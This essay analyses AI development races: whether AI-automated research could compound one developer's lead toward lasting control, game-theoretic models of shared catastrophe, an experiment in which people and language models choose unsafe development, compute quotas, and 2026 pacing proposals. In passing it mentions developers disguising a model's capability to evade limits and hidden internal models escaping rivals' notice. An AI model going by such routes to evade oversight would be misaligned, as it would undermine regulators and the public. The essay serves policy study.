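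In a note for METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's authors call the calculation very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR also criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey, because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge such gains accurately. In the same review, METR (2026) added that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automates it. Claude's lack of full autonomy is therefore only limited reassurance.

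An acceleration could also end quickly. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the computing power. If AI eliminated the computing power needed for one, training would become only twice as efficient, and further progress would depend on the other. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick only the apples they can reach. A leader would slow down once its agents had found the easy improvements, and a follower with slightly older agents could then find many of the same ones.

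Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to accelerate at first in work that a computer can check easily, such as programming and mathematics. A company could pull far ahead in those fields without improving as quickly at running a factory or judging a political crisis. Such a lead might matter for computer attacks fairly soon, but lasting control would probably require much more, including command of physical industry.

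### How to tell whether leads are compounding

Public rankings could miss a growing lead because companies use models internally before releasing them. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that the median OpenAI researcher used about $160 worth of AI a day in July and about $600 by late August. His best guess is that staff had gained access to the model that OpenAI released in September as GPT-6 Astra. If so, they had it about a month before customers did. By comparison, the median model leads Epoch's index for seven weeks. But rivals also have unreleased models, so this doesn't show that OpenAI's lead was growing.

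Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public tests can't show how much AI speeds up its own development, and that measuring it requires evidence from inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an extreme acceleration might be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Most of the relevant information comes from what companies choose to release.

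Faster progress alone wouldn't show whether an AI lead can last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a model to show that feedback can begin to amplify itself before progress visibly accelerates, and that rapid progress can occur without such feedback. Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not lengthen any company's lead, because several companies could accelerate together.

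Suppose a leader reaches three successive levels of capability in January, July and October. If its closest rival reaches them in May, November and February, both are speeding up, but the rival stays four months behind. If the rival instead reaches them in May, the following January and the September after that, its lag grows from four months to six and then to 11. The second pattern would be evidence that the lead was compounding, especially if the rival had as much computing power as the leader.

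Even if the rival's lag stays constant, the leader could have a military advantage, because the same lag means a larger difference in capability when progress is faster. To gain lasting control, the leader would still have to turn that difference into power before the rival reached the same level.

Rivals can often keep pace because the leader sells its models, which they can use in their own research. Their lag would be more likely to lengthen if the leader kept its best models to itself, or spent its extra revenue on computing power that others couldn't afford. Chinese models have trailed American ones by as much as 14 months and later recovered, so a lag would suggest a new pattern only if it exceeded 14 months or kept growing over several generations of models.

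Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between staff and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. A regulator looking for a compounding lead would need these figures from at least two rivals, including figures for unreleased models.

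## Whether a shared catastrophe restrains the racers

If a fish stock collapses, every crew that depends on it loses its income. Crews that know this still race, partly because other boats take some of the fish a cautious crew leaves in the water. In the earlier example, two racing boats each put in 6 units of effort. If one cut back to 4, the other would do best by going up to 7, which would undo half of the first crew's restraint. Total effort would still fall, from 12 units to 11.

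For AI developers facing a catastrophe that would destroy everyone's prize, the question is again how much of the danger goes away when one of them holds back. In some models, even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe has no effect on the decision to race, while in others enough danger stops the race. The models differ mainly in their assumptions about what the rival will do.

### A rival that would deploy anyway

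The bleakest answer comes from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which David Tan revised in May 2026. Two states are about to deploy AGI, meaning put it into use. The first to do so is the leader and the other is the follower. The system is safe with probability π and is then worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state D. The leader also pays a cost, I. The expected payoffs are:

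Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state prefers to lead when the first payoff is larger than the second. The expected cost of the catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is in both, so it disappears when we subtract one from the other. The state therefore prefers to lead when:

V > I / [(1 − 2S)π]

Suppose I is 1, π is 0.8, D is 50 and the follower gets nothing. Each state would rather lead than follow if the system is worth more than 1.25, the preemption threshold. But the leader has an expected loss of 10 from the catastrophe, so it breaks even only if the system is worth 13.75. The follower also has an expected loss of 10, so the two states together gain only if the system is worth more than 26.25, the joint optimum.

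If the system is worth between 1.25 and 13.75, a state deploys it even though it expects a loss. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If the system is worth 5, for example, the leader expects −7 and the follower −10. Both would do better, at zero, if neither deployed, but each would rather lead and get −7 than follow and get −10. If D were 500, they would expect −97 and −100, and leading would still be better by 3. The break-even threshold would rise to 126.25 while the preemption threshold stayed at 1.25, so a worse catastrophe widens the suicide region.

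The probability of a catastrophe matters a little, because a leader whose system fails gets no prize. If π fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the preemption threshold would rise from 1.25 to 2.

The result depends on Tan's comparison of leading with following, in which a state that waits faces the same catastrophe from its rival's system, at once and with the same probability. In a fishery, this would mean that the second boat immediately caught every fish the first one left.

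Suppose instead that the rival might also hold back, and that both states get zero if neither deploys. The table extends Tan's example to show how valuable the system must be before a state deploys it.

| Chance that the rival deploys if this state waits | Threshold when D is 50 | Threshold when D is 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 13.75 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 63.75 |
| 0% | 13.75 | 126.25 |

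The catastrophe cancels out completely only in the first row. If there is even a 10 percent chance that the rival will hold back, a large enough catastrophe can deter a state from deploying.

Tan accepts that the prospect of a shared catastrophe restrains states with nuclear weapons. A state that doesn't strike first normally survives, so the damage a nuclear war would do is a reason not to strike. He also accepts that the leader in a race could wait if reliable inspections showed that its rival was far from being able to deploy, but he expects the pressure to return once the rival gets close.

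The model also leaves out most of the benefit of extra time. Tan assumes that π rises with the time spent on safety research, but he calculates his thresholds from payoffs at a single moment. If the rival used a delay to make its system 90 percent likely to be safe, the loss from waiting would be 5 instead of 10, and the preemption threshold would rise to 7.5.

The opposite belief is more dangerous. If a state thinks its system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 percent, it expects to lose 15 by waiting. It would then deploy even a system worth nothing to stop the rival from deploying first. Tan calls this extra motive the saviour premium, and it grows with the size of the catastrophe. Two states could each believe that their own system is the safer one.

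Tan doubts that a smaller AI disaster would frighten states into cooperating, as some people hope, because a higher estimate of D doesn't change the preemption threshold. He makes an exception for a disaster severe enough to bring in rules that change the payoffs. A disaster could also change what each state expects the other to do. If it persuaded a state that its rival was only 50 percent likely to deploy, the threshold in the table would rise from 1.25 to 7.5 without any new rules.

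A penalty that only the leader pays doesn't cancel out. Tan calculates that a bond of 2D, or 100 in the example, would raise the preemption threshold to the joint optimum of 26.25 if the leader lost the bond whenever its system proved unsafe. He concedes that nobody could post a bond worth twice the damage from global ruin. But under his scheme, anyone who deployed without a safety certificate would lose the bond, whether or not the system failed. A guaranteed loss of 20 would deter as well as a 20 percent chance of losing 100, so the bond could be much smaller than his formula gives. He would combine the bond with a share of the prize for the follower.

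### States that can choose to pause

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model an earlier stage of the race, before either country has AGI. Each country chooses between working at a baseline pace and working faster with less effort to reduce risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and gets the larger benefit, but the other also gains something.

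If the benefit of being first outweighs the added risk, both countries go faster, even though both might prefer to go slowly together. If the risk outweighs the benefit, they may still go faster because each fears that the other will, but an agreement to go slowly is more stable. Tan attributes the difference from his own result to timing. In his model, the race has already started and each country assumes the other will speed up.

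*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, likewise finds that adding cumulative shared risks to such a game could create conditions for cooperation.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assign numbers to a similar choice. Two states decide whether to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, while a state that pauses and wins has none. If the winner keeps control, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, so the winner takes everything when W is 1. If the winner loses control, the result is a catastrophe in which both states lose C.

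Racing improves a state's chance of winning. If two equally capable states make different choices, the one that races wins with probability:

1 / [1 + exp(−0.15/σ)]

Roussel and colleagues call σ (sigma) technological uncertainty. The racing state wins about 82 percent of the time when σ is 0.1 and about 68 percent when σ is 0.2. The table, calculated from their formulas, shows how large C must be before a state prefers to pause.

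| Two equally capable states | C needed if the rival pauses | C needed if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, racer wins 82% of the time | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 1, racer wins 68% of the time | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, racer wins 82% of the time | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| W = 1, racer always wins | 2.3 | No C is large enough |

The last row explains much of the disagreement with Tan. If a racing rival is certain to win, pausing can't prevent the catastrophe, so C cancels just as D does in Tan's model. If the rival pauses, however, the state's own decision determines whether there is any danger, and a catastrophe whose harm is 2.3 times the value of the prize is enough to stop the state from racing. Tan's result is therefore correct for a state that is sure its rival will race and would certainly lose by pausing.

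In the first row, any value of C between 1.6 and 8.9 produces a trust dilemma of the kind Katzke and Futerman describe. Suppose C is 5. Each state expects 0.50 if both pause and −0.33 if both race. If only one races, the racing state expects 0.08 and the pausing state expects −0.43. With these figures, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is more than about 20 percent likely to pause.

The problem is different when one state is much stronger. Suppose it would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice. When σ is 0.1, W is 1 and C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the stronger state pauses whatever its rival does. The weaker state races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. An agreement would have to offer the weaker state something in return for pausing.

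A pause in this model is milder than a ban. If both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence and wins, but does so safely. If a moratorium stopped everyone from building it, neither state would win, and the moratorium's appeal would depend on how much the states liked the status quo.

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see the cost as high. They cite surveys, expert statements and the safety institutes that several governments have set up since 2023. This is weak evidence about C, because a person can tell a pollster that AI might cause extinction without saying how that compares with losing a race to China. They also cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

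### Companies that earn profits along the way

In the models so far, the race ends with one winner. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (September 2026) assume that two companies earn profits all the time, and that a disaster would end both companies' profits for good. At any moment, a company earns:

exp(αA₁ − βA₂)

A₁ is a company's own capability and A₂ is its rival's. The company's profits grow with its own progress at a rate set by α (alpha) and shrink with its rival's at a rate set by β (beta). Each company sees what the other has built, and can pause at any time and start again later.

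Safety research raises the safe level of capability at a steady speed g, where 1 is the fastest a company can advance and 0 is a standstill. If the more advanced of the two companies goes above that level, both are exposed to a hazard. The companies are pacing if they advance together at speed g.

Suppose, with invented figures, that α is 0.3 a year, β is 0.2 and g is 0.5. Profits grow by about 10 percent a year if both companies race and 5 percent if both pace. Suppose also that the hazard is the same at any distance above the safe level. If it is below 5 percent a year, the extra growth is worth the danger, and the companies race. In general, this first cutoff is:

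(1 − g)(α − β)

If the hazard is above 5 percent, both would be better off pacing. But a company whose rival will race regardless gives up 15 points of its own growth for as long as it paces. Slowing down alone pays only if the hazard is above 15 percent a year, and the general formula for this second cutoff is:

(1 − g)α

Between the cutoffs, the companies may race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above the second cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not.

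At a hazard of 10 percent, for example, the companies could get stuck either pacing or racing. If they discount future profits at 12 percent a year, pacing is worth about 14.3 years of current profits to each company, and racing only about 8.3. They might still race, even though a disaster would then be more likely than not within ten years.

The catastrophe affects the leader's choice here because the leader can reduce the danger by slowing down and has profits to protect. The follower can't reduce the danger by pausing, since the danger depends only on the most advanced system. So in the pacing equilibrium, the follower always races to catch up, and the leader may wait for it, giving up its lead.

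Evenly matched companies still race if they are already far above the safe level, because their existing systems stay dangerous until safety research catches up. In the example with a 10 percent hazard, they would pause if catching up took less than about 4.3 years and race if it took longer. Frightening companies into pausing therefore works best early, before they are far above the safe level.

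Faster safety research makes pacing easier because the companies give up less growth by waiting for it. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall from 5 and 15 percent to 2 and 6 percent.

If rivalry were stronger, with β at 0.29 instead of 0.2, each company's progress would almost cancel the other's, as in an arms race. The first cutoff would fall to 0.5 percent a year, because the companies would gain almost nothing if both raced. But a company would still lose just as much by slowing down alone, so the second cutoff would stay at 15 percent and both companies could keep racing for almost no gain.

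### Capabilities that rivals can't see

Pacing is harder to sustain when a company can build a system in secret. Fudenberg and Koh model the secrecy as a fixed lag between building a system and deploying it. A company can race for the length of the lag before its rival finds out, and by then it has a lead that the rival can't remove.

The longest lag that still allows pacing depends heavily on the hazard. With the same invented figures, it is about 7.7 years at a hazard of 10 percent a year, 17 months at 6 percent, and less than 9 months at 5.5 percent. At 5 percent, any lag prevents pacing. Secrecy matters most when the hazard is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. If the hazard is high enough that a company would slow down even while its rival raced, pacing is possible with any lag.

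Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators report on their internal progress. They assume that a system creates neither profit nor danger until its developer deploys it. But a company that used a hidden model in its own research could gain more from secrecy than these figures imply, and could cause a disaster before its rival knew the model existed.

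### What people do in a simulated race

These models assume that players calculate their payoffs correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave, with about 340 participants playing in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or both split the points if they were level.

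A winner who had made unsafe choices could lose everything, including points from earlier rounds. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds they had played unsafely, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent. The loser kept their points from earlier rounds, no matter how many unsafe choices they had made.

When the maximum risk was 90 percent, taking risks to win was usually a bad bet. In a nine-round race against a safe opponent, a player who always chose unsafe development would win with about 122 points but keep them only one time in ten, for an expected 12. Two players who always chose safe development would get 59 each. Participants still chose unsafe development often, and Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference between the groups with maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices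 either.

The opponent's behaviour predicted players' choices better. After an opponent's unsafe choice, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development were roughly 1.8 times as high. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, like the weaker teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, but the evidence for this is weaker. The effect was only just significant in one analysis and not significant in another. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed.

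The experiment can't test Tan's cancellation result, because only the winner faces the danger. A player who holds back and loses is safe, whereas the follower in Tan's model suffers the same catastrophe as the leader. The risk in the experiment is closer to Tan's bond. If people respond weakly even to a danger they can escape by losing, they might also respond weakly to one they can't escape. But governments and companies have more time to think than participants in an experiment, and much more at stake.

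Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, and 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

These differences don't show which models would be safer in a real race. When Pham and colleagues separately tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22 percent of the time. Small changes in the instructions also affected behavior. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano took more risks when behind, as people do. When the instructions described the company's executive as willing to take large risks, it took more risks when ahead.

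### Which facts decide between the models

Whether the risk of a shared catastrophe restrains a racer depends partly on what the racer would keep if it lost the race. A company that expects years of profits in second place has a reason to avoid a catastrophe that would end them, and several AI companies now earn large revenues. But a company that expects a rival's victory to end its profits is close to the position of Tan's follower, as is a state that expects a rival's victory to end its independence.

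Racers also need to see what their rivals are doing, because they can't reward restraint or respond to a sprint that they don't know about. But inspections can reveal that a rival is about to deploy, so they are most useful while both sides are still far from a system that could decide the race.

A pause is less risky if the party that pauses can start again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company can pause for a short time, see whether its rival does the same, and resume if it doesn't. In Tan's model, one deployment settles everything, so a company can't test its rival's intentions first. AI companies have repeatedly overtaken one another, which suggests that a company can still regain its market position after a short pause. That would become harder if automated research made leads grow.

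Restraint also depends on how bad each side thinks a catastrophe would be, and one side's fear isn't enough to stop both from racing. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with two equally capable states, W at 1 and σ at 0.1, a state that thinks a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as winning would be good will pause whatever its rival does. A state that thinks the two are about equal will race even if its rival has paused. If these two states face each other, the racing state wins 82 percent of the time, and the chance of a catastrophe is about 12 percent, compared with 15 percent if both had raced. By pausing, the cautious state gives up most of its chance of winning and reduces the risk of a catastrophe by about a fifth.

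## Whether limits and quotas can slow a race for a prize

If a limit bound every competitor, a cautious one would not have to pause alone. Fishery managers have tried capping the fleet's total catch, giving each boat its own quota, and letting owners sell their quotas to one another. In AI, a government could limit computing power, large training runs, or how soon a company may use one model to build the next. But unlike a fishing crew, which mainly wants fish, an AI developer may mainly want to be ahead of the others.

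### A cap on the industry's total

A cap on the total catch protects the fish, but crews still race for the largest share of the catch, as they did for Alaska halibut. The AI equivalent would be a cap on the total computing power developers may use for training, with no rule about who gets it.

Chipmakers can normally respond to demand by making more chips. Under a cap on total computing power, whatever one company used would leave less for the others. The cap would therefore turn computing power into a common-pool resource and add a depletion race to the race for the prize.

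Suppose two laboratories compete for a prize of 100 and may use a total of 10 units of computing power, allocated first come, first served. If a laboratory's chance of winning equals its share of the units, each unit is worth 10 to whoever gets it, even if it costs only 1 to run. The laboratories might then spend up to 100, the whole value of the prize, on getting the units, for example by hiring lobbyists or building data centres before they need them.

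A cap on total AI training could still make everyone safer if the danger depends on how much training the industry does. But a company shut out once the cap is reached might lose its only chance at a lasting lead, while a fishing crew that arrives after the catch limit is reached loses a season's income.

### A quota for each developer

A fishing quota works because no other boat may take the fish reserved for a crew. A quota of computing power would also end the race to acquire computing power, but it would give each developer only a chance of winning the prize, and that chance would depend on the other developers' quotas.

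Suppose one laboratory has 30 units of computing power and another has 20, giving them a 60 and 40 percent chance of winning. Quotas of 3 and 2 units would save 45 units without changing either laboratory's chances. Equal quotas of 2.5 would save just as much but lower the leader's chance by 10 percentage points. The leader will therefore want quotas proportional to current computing power, while the follower will want equal ones.

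A limit on pace can also favour one side even when it looks neutral. In Gan's model, the odds of winning depend on how many months apart the developers finish. With the baseline figures, a developer that would finish in 18 months beats a single rival that would finish in 24 about 61 percent of the time. A rule that delayed both by a year would not change those odds, but one that doubled both times would widen the gap from 6 months to 12 and raise the leader's chance to 71 percent.

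There is also the problem of what to count. The catch is what crews want, so a limit on it covers most of what they compete for. Computing power is only one ingredient of a better model, and developers can also compete through software. How much a limit on chips would save depends on how the two combine:

- If software and chips multiply each other's effect, two equal laboratories competing for a prize of 100 would spend 25 each on chips and another 25 each on software. A limit of 1 on chips would save each of them 24, but they would still spend 25 on software.
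- If software can fully replace chips, each would spend 25 in total. With a limit of 1 on chips, each would spend the other 24 on software, and the limit would save nothing.

When regulators set quotas by the well on the East Texas field, oil companies exploited a similar gap by drilling more wells. The gap in a computing quota would also grow as algorithms improved. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a company could do about three times as much with the same quota after a year. The regulator would have to keep cutting the quota to hold progress steady.

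Limits on training runs would be easy to get around if companies could make each run larger or do more of the training afterwards. A limit on capability would cover gains from software as well as from chips. But somebody would have to test each model, and a company near the limit would have a reason to make its model look weaker than it was.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

Five countries once agreed to quotas in a contest over relative naval strength. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning expensive new battleships. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they stop and named the ships each country should scrap. In February 1922, the three countries signed a treaty with France and Italy that limited the total tonnage of each country's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers)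 and aircraft carriers.

| | Capital ships, tons | Aircraft carriers, tons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The capital ship limits for the three largest navies were in the ratio 5:5:3. The five countries also agreed to build almost no new capital ships for ten years, and to keep any later ones below 35,000 tons. The United States had authorised 16 capital ships in 1916. It finished three of them as battleships, turned two into aircraft carriers and cancelled the other eleven.

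The agreement was possible partly because every country could save money by building less and still keep its navy's relative size. Agreeing on those relative sizes was hard. Japanese planners wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage, which they thought necessary to defeat an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific. They accepted 60 percent after the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific possessions. Hughes also knew that Japan would settle for 60 percent, because American codebreakers were reading the Japanese government's instructions to its delegates.

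The rivalry then moved to cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit how many a country could build. All five navies began building cruisers close to the maximum size, and Japan and Italy built some that exceeded it. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a limit. Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer, larger ones. In London in 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan set limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not accept them.

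Many Japanese naval officers had never accepted a lower limit than the United States and Britain had. In 1934 Japan demanded equal limits, and when the two countries refused, it gave the required two years' notice to end the treaty. The limits expired at the end of 1936. The following year Japan began building the battleship Yamato, which displaced more than 60,000 tons.

Quotas therefore held back the most expensive part of a contest between states for more than a decade, with no court to enforce them. But battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so a country that discovered a violation had time to respond. Two years' notice also gave the others time to start building again. If AI research speeds up as much as Gan assumes, two years would be longer than the whole takeoff.

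### Racing for a larger quota

The Washington quotas were based largely on the ships each country already had, so a country gained by finishing a ship before the limits were set. Japan commissioned the battleship Mutsu less than three weeks before the conference opened. The Americans wanted it scrapped as unfinished, but Japan insisted on keeping it. In return, the agreement, which was meant to reduce navies, let the United States complete two more battleships and Britain build two new ones.

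*Allocation and Uncertainty* (Nash, 2008) explains how the way permits are given out can speed up a race. Governments often give permits to existing users in proportion to past use, which is called grandfathering. This is simple to administer and helps win the support of people who would otherwise lose from a new rule. But if people know that heavy use will earn them larger permits, they have a reason to use more while they can. They then race for the permits as well as for the resource.

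In a prize race, basing future chances of winning on current spending can cancel the whole saving from a limit. Suppose two laboratories compete for a prize of 100 this year and another next year. In an open race, each spends 25 a year, or 50 over the two years. A regulator then announces that nobody may spend anything next year, and that each laboratory's chance of winning next year's prize will equal its share of this year's spending. Spending this year now counts towards prizes worth 200, so each laboratory spends 50 this year. Total spending is the same as in the open race, but it all happens in the first year.

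Nash's remedy is to base permits on a period before the government announced its plan, when nobody could have been trying to build up a record. Some American fishery quotas work this way. But after governments have done this several times, people begin to expect it and may use more in advance or lobby for a base period that suits them. Nash therefore suggests varying the criteria unpredictably, within limits.

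AI executives have discussed limits in public since at least September 2026, so companies could already have manipulated a record from 2027. An earlier base year would avoid this but would fix the companies' positions as they were then. Anthropic, for example, had much less revenue than OpenAI before it caught up, so quotas based on old revenue would favor OpenAI. Equal quotas would avoid arguments over past records but would give a large company a reason to split in two and claim two quotas.

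Nash also considers auctioning the quotas, which would remove any reason to build up a record. In a prize race, however, the highest bidder might be the company that expects to gain the most from dominating the others. The same problem arises if companies can sell their quotas.

### Why selling quotas is riskier in AI

Trading quotas usually helps a fishery. Suppose one crew spends $3 to land a pound of fish and another spends $1. If the first sells the second a quota of 10,000 pounds, the fleet saves $20,000, and the price of the quota determines how the two crews split the saving. The total catch stays the same, and a third crew can still catch its own quota.

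Trading could also move AI quotas to the companies that use computing power best. But in a contest for a single prize, two companies can profit from a trade even if the buyer uses the computing power no better than the seller. Suppose three equally good companies have one unit of computing power each, and one sells its unit to another. If chances of winning are proportional to computing power, the buyer's chance is two thirds and the third company's remains one third. But if chances are proportional to the square of computing power, the buyer's chance is 80 percent, and the third company's falls from 33 to 20 percent. With a prize of 100, the buyer and seller together gain about 13 on average, all at the third company's expense.

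A leader may also be willing to pay more for a quota than its rival can earn with it. Suppose two developers would earn 40 each if they competed, while a single developer would earn 100. The leader would gain 60 if its rival left, and the rival would lose 40, so both would be better off if the leader bought the rival's quota for any price between 40 and 60. But customers would then face a monopoly, and other states might face an opponent too strong to resist. A company that bought every halibut quota would still have to compete with sellers of other fish, and would gain no power over anyone else's safety.

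A regulator could cap how much quota one company may hold, as managers did for halibut, but nobody knows how large a share would give a company a decisive lead. The countries in the Washington treaty avoided this question because they had no right to sell tonnage to one another. They also promised not to sell warships to foreign navies.

However, fewer competitors could reduce the risk of an accident. In Gan's model, a catastrophe is less likely with two developers than with three. A sale that brings one company closer to dominance may therefore also slow the race.

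### Giving the prize to one developer early

If a government handled AI the way Lueck expects the law to handle a race for a whole stock, it would choose one developer while that developer was clearly ahead, give it the sole right to build more advanced systems, and stop the others. The government could also run the project itself. Several governments could run one jointly, though they would have to decide who controlled it.

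The case for a single developer is strong if the race itself causes most of the danger. That developer would have no rival to beat and would bear all the damage to its own business. With N set to 1 in Gan's formula, the condition for accepting another month of delay becomes V = r, the same as under a common rule. The probability of catastrophe would then be about 6 percent instead of 75 percent. The industry would also avoid paying several companies to do the same research.

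But the calculation leaves out foreign competitors and assumes that the developer wouldn't use its position against anyone. A monopoly could be an improvement for people who mainly fear an accident. Others mainly fear that someone will gain lasting control, and early assignment determines who that will be and removes the competitors who might have prevented it.

The comparison with whaling and patents is weaker here. A whaling crew that gave up one whale could look for another. A patent expires after some years, and a court can limit how its owner uses it. But if the owner of an AI monopoly became stronger than the government that granted it, no one could take the monopoly back.

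It is also unclear which developer a government should choose. AI companies have overtaken one another every few months, so the candidates would differ very little, and Lueck's argument is weakest in that case. If developers knew that a choice was coming, they would race to be ahead on the day it was made or spend heavily on lobbying.

The gap between countries is larger and has lasted longer than the gap between companies, so the argument for early assignment favors the United States more clearly than any company. But no authority could assign the technology to the United States and make China accept the decision. China would have a reason to speed up or to attack the project before it succeeded, as Katzke and Futerman warn. Early assignment therefore looks more workable within one country than between rival countries, though it would still need strong limits on the chosen developer.

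### One developer's restraint compared with a rule for all

A company could also adopt a limit on its own and hope that others followed. Gan calculates what would happen if one of three developers did so while the other two chose whatever pace suited them. All three start by devoting 50 percent of their computing power to capability research, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe.

| Research share of the restrained developer | Research share its rivals then choose | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if all three adopted the same limit |
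|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each case, when one of the three developers slows down, the others partly follow, but the reduction is still only 27 to 30 percent of what a common rule would achieve.

The rivals slow down because they are more likely to win. When one developer almost stops, each rival wins nearly half the time, and a month's head start raises that rival's expected payoff by about 2.25 percent instead of 2.5. This lowers the hurdle for accepting another month of delay from 8.3 percent to about 7.5.

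Rivals would not always respond this way. Near equal positions, a small slowdown by one developer leads the others to slow down only if:

Π / B > N(N − 2)

Here Π is the prize and B is the value of each developer's continuing business. With three developers, the prize must be worth more than three times B for a very small slowdown by one developer to slow its rivals. Gan assumes it is worth exactly three times B, so such a slowdown has no effect on the rivals. If the prize were smaller, they would speed up.

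A joint promise to slow down would also fail in the model if nobody enforced it. At the pace that is best for all three, another month of delay is worth far less than a racing developer would need to accept it, so each would go faster. Gan doesn't consider that developers might monitor one another and punish violations.

Gan applies these results to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Each company promised to monitor its models through internal controls and have an internal team check that the controls work. An external auditor and an independent board committee would also provide oversight. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

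Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each developer would still gain as much from speeding up. Audits might persuade companies to do more safety research, but in the model this has a limited effect. If every developer had to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, developers would respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. With the same amount of safety research and a common rule on pace, the probability would be about 4 percent.

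The response in the model is probably too strong. Developers in the model earn nothing from customers until the takeoff period ends, so they use all their computing power for safety and capability research and none to serve customers. Real companies need that revenue to pay for their chips. Gan also doesn't model how well the audits work. If auditors could measure how fast companies were moving, the accord might help to enforce a later speed limit, even though it doesn't contain one.

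### Proposals to limit speed in 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published about two weeks before the accord, Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law made coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would do the same.

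Amodei does not want to stop training models. Many people who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which also calls for slower progress, seem to agree. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi quotes one signatory, Dean Ball, who says that he and most of the signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. Such a limit, like a catch limit set above the fleet's current catch, would have no effect unless automated research made progress much faster.

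Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's call but doubted that research would slow. He said companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would reduce some dangers of misuse, but it wouldn't slow a race that companies could win with models they used internally. It might help the leader, because rivals could no longer buy access to its best model.

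On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay with principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the two that concern speed. A company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. The agency could also block the training or release of models that passed certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but doesn't say what the levels should be.

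Unlike a quota of chips, the waiting period could make being first worth less. If it applied only to models ahead of all others, the leader would have to wait while its rivals caught up, and a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up a typical lead on Epoch AI's index. Companies would then have less reason to hurry. But the leader could still use its older models and its staff during the wait, and it might try to avoid the rule by making a new model look like a small improvement.

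Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and may lengthen the wait later. It has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

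In Gan's baseline, a developer that finished six weeks after two equal rivals would still win the prize 31 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three finished together. A delay of that length would therefore only slightly lower Anthropic's chance of winning, but it would also do little to reduce the risk unless other developers delayed too.

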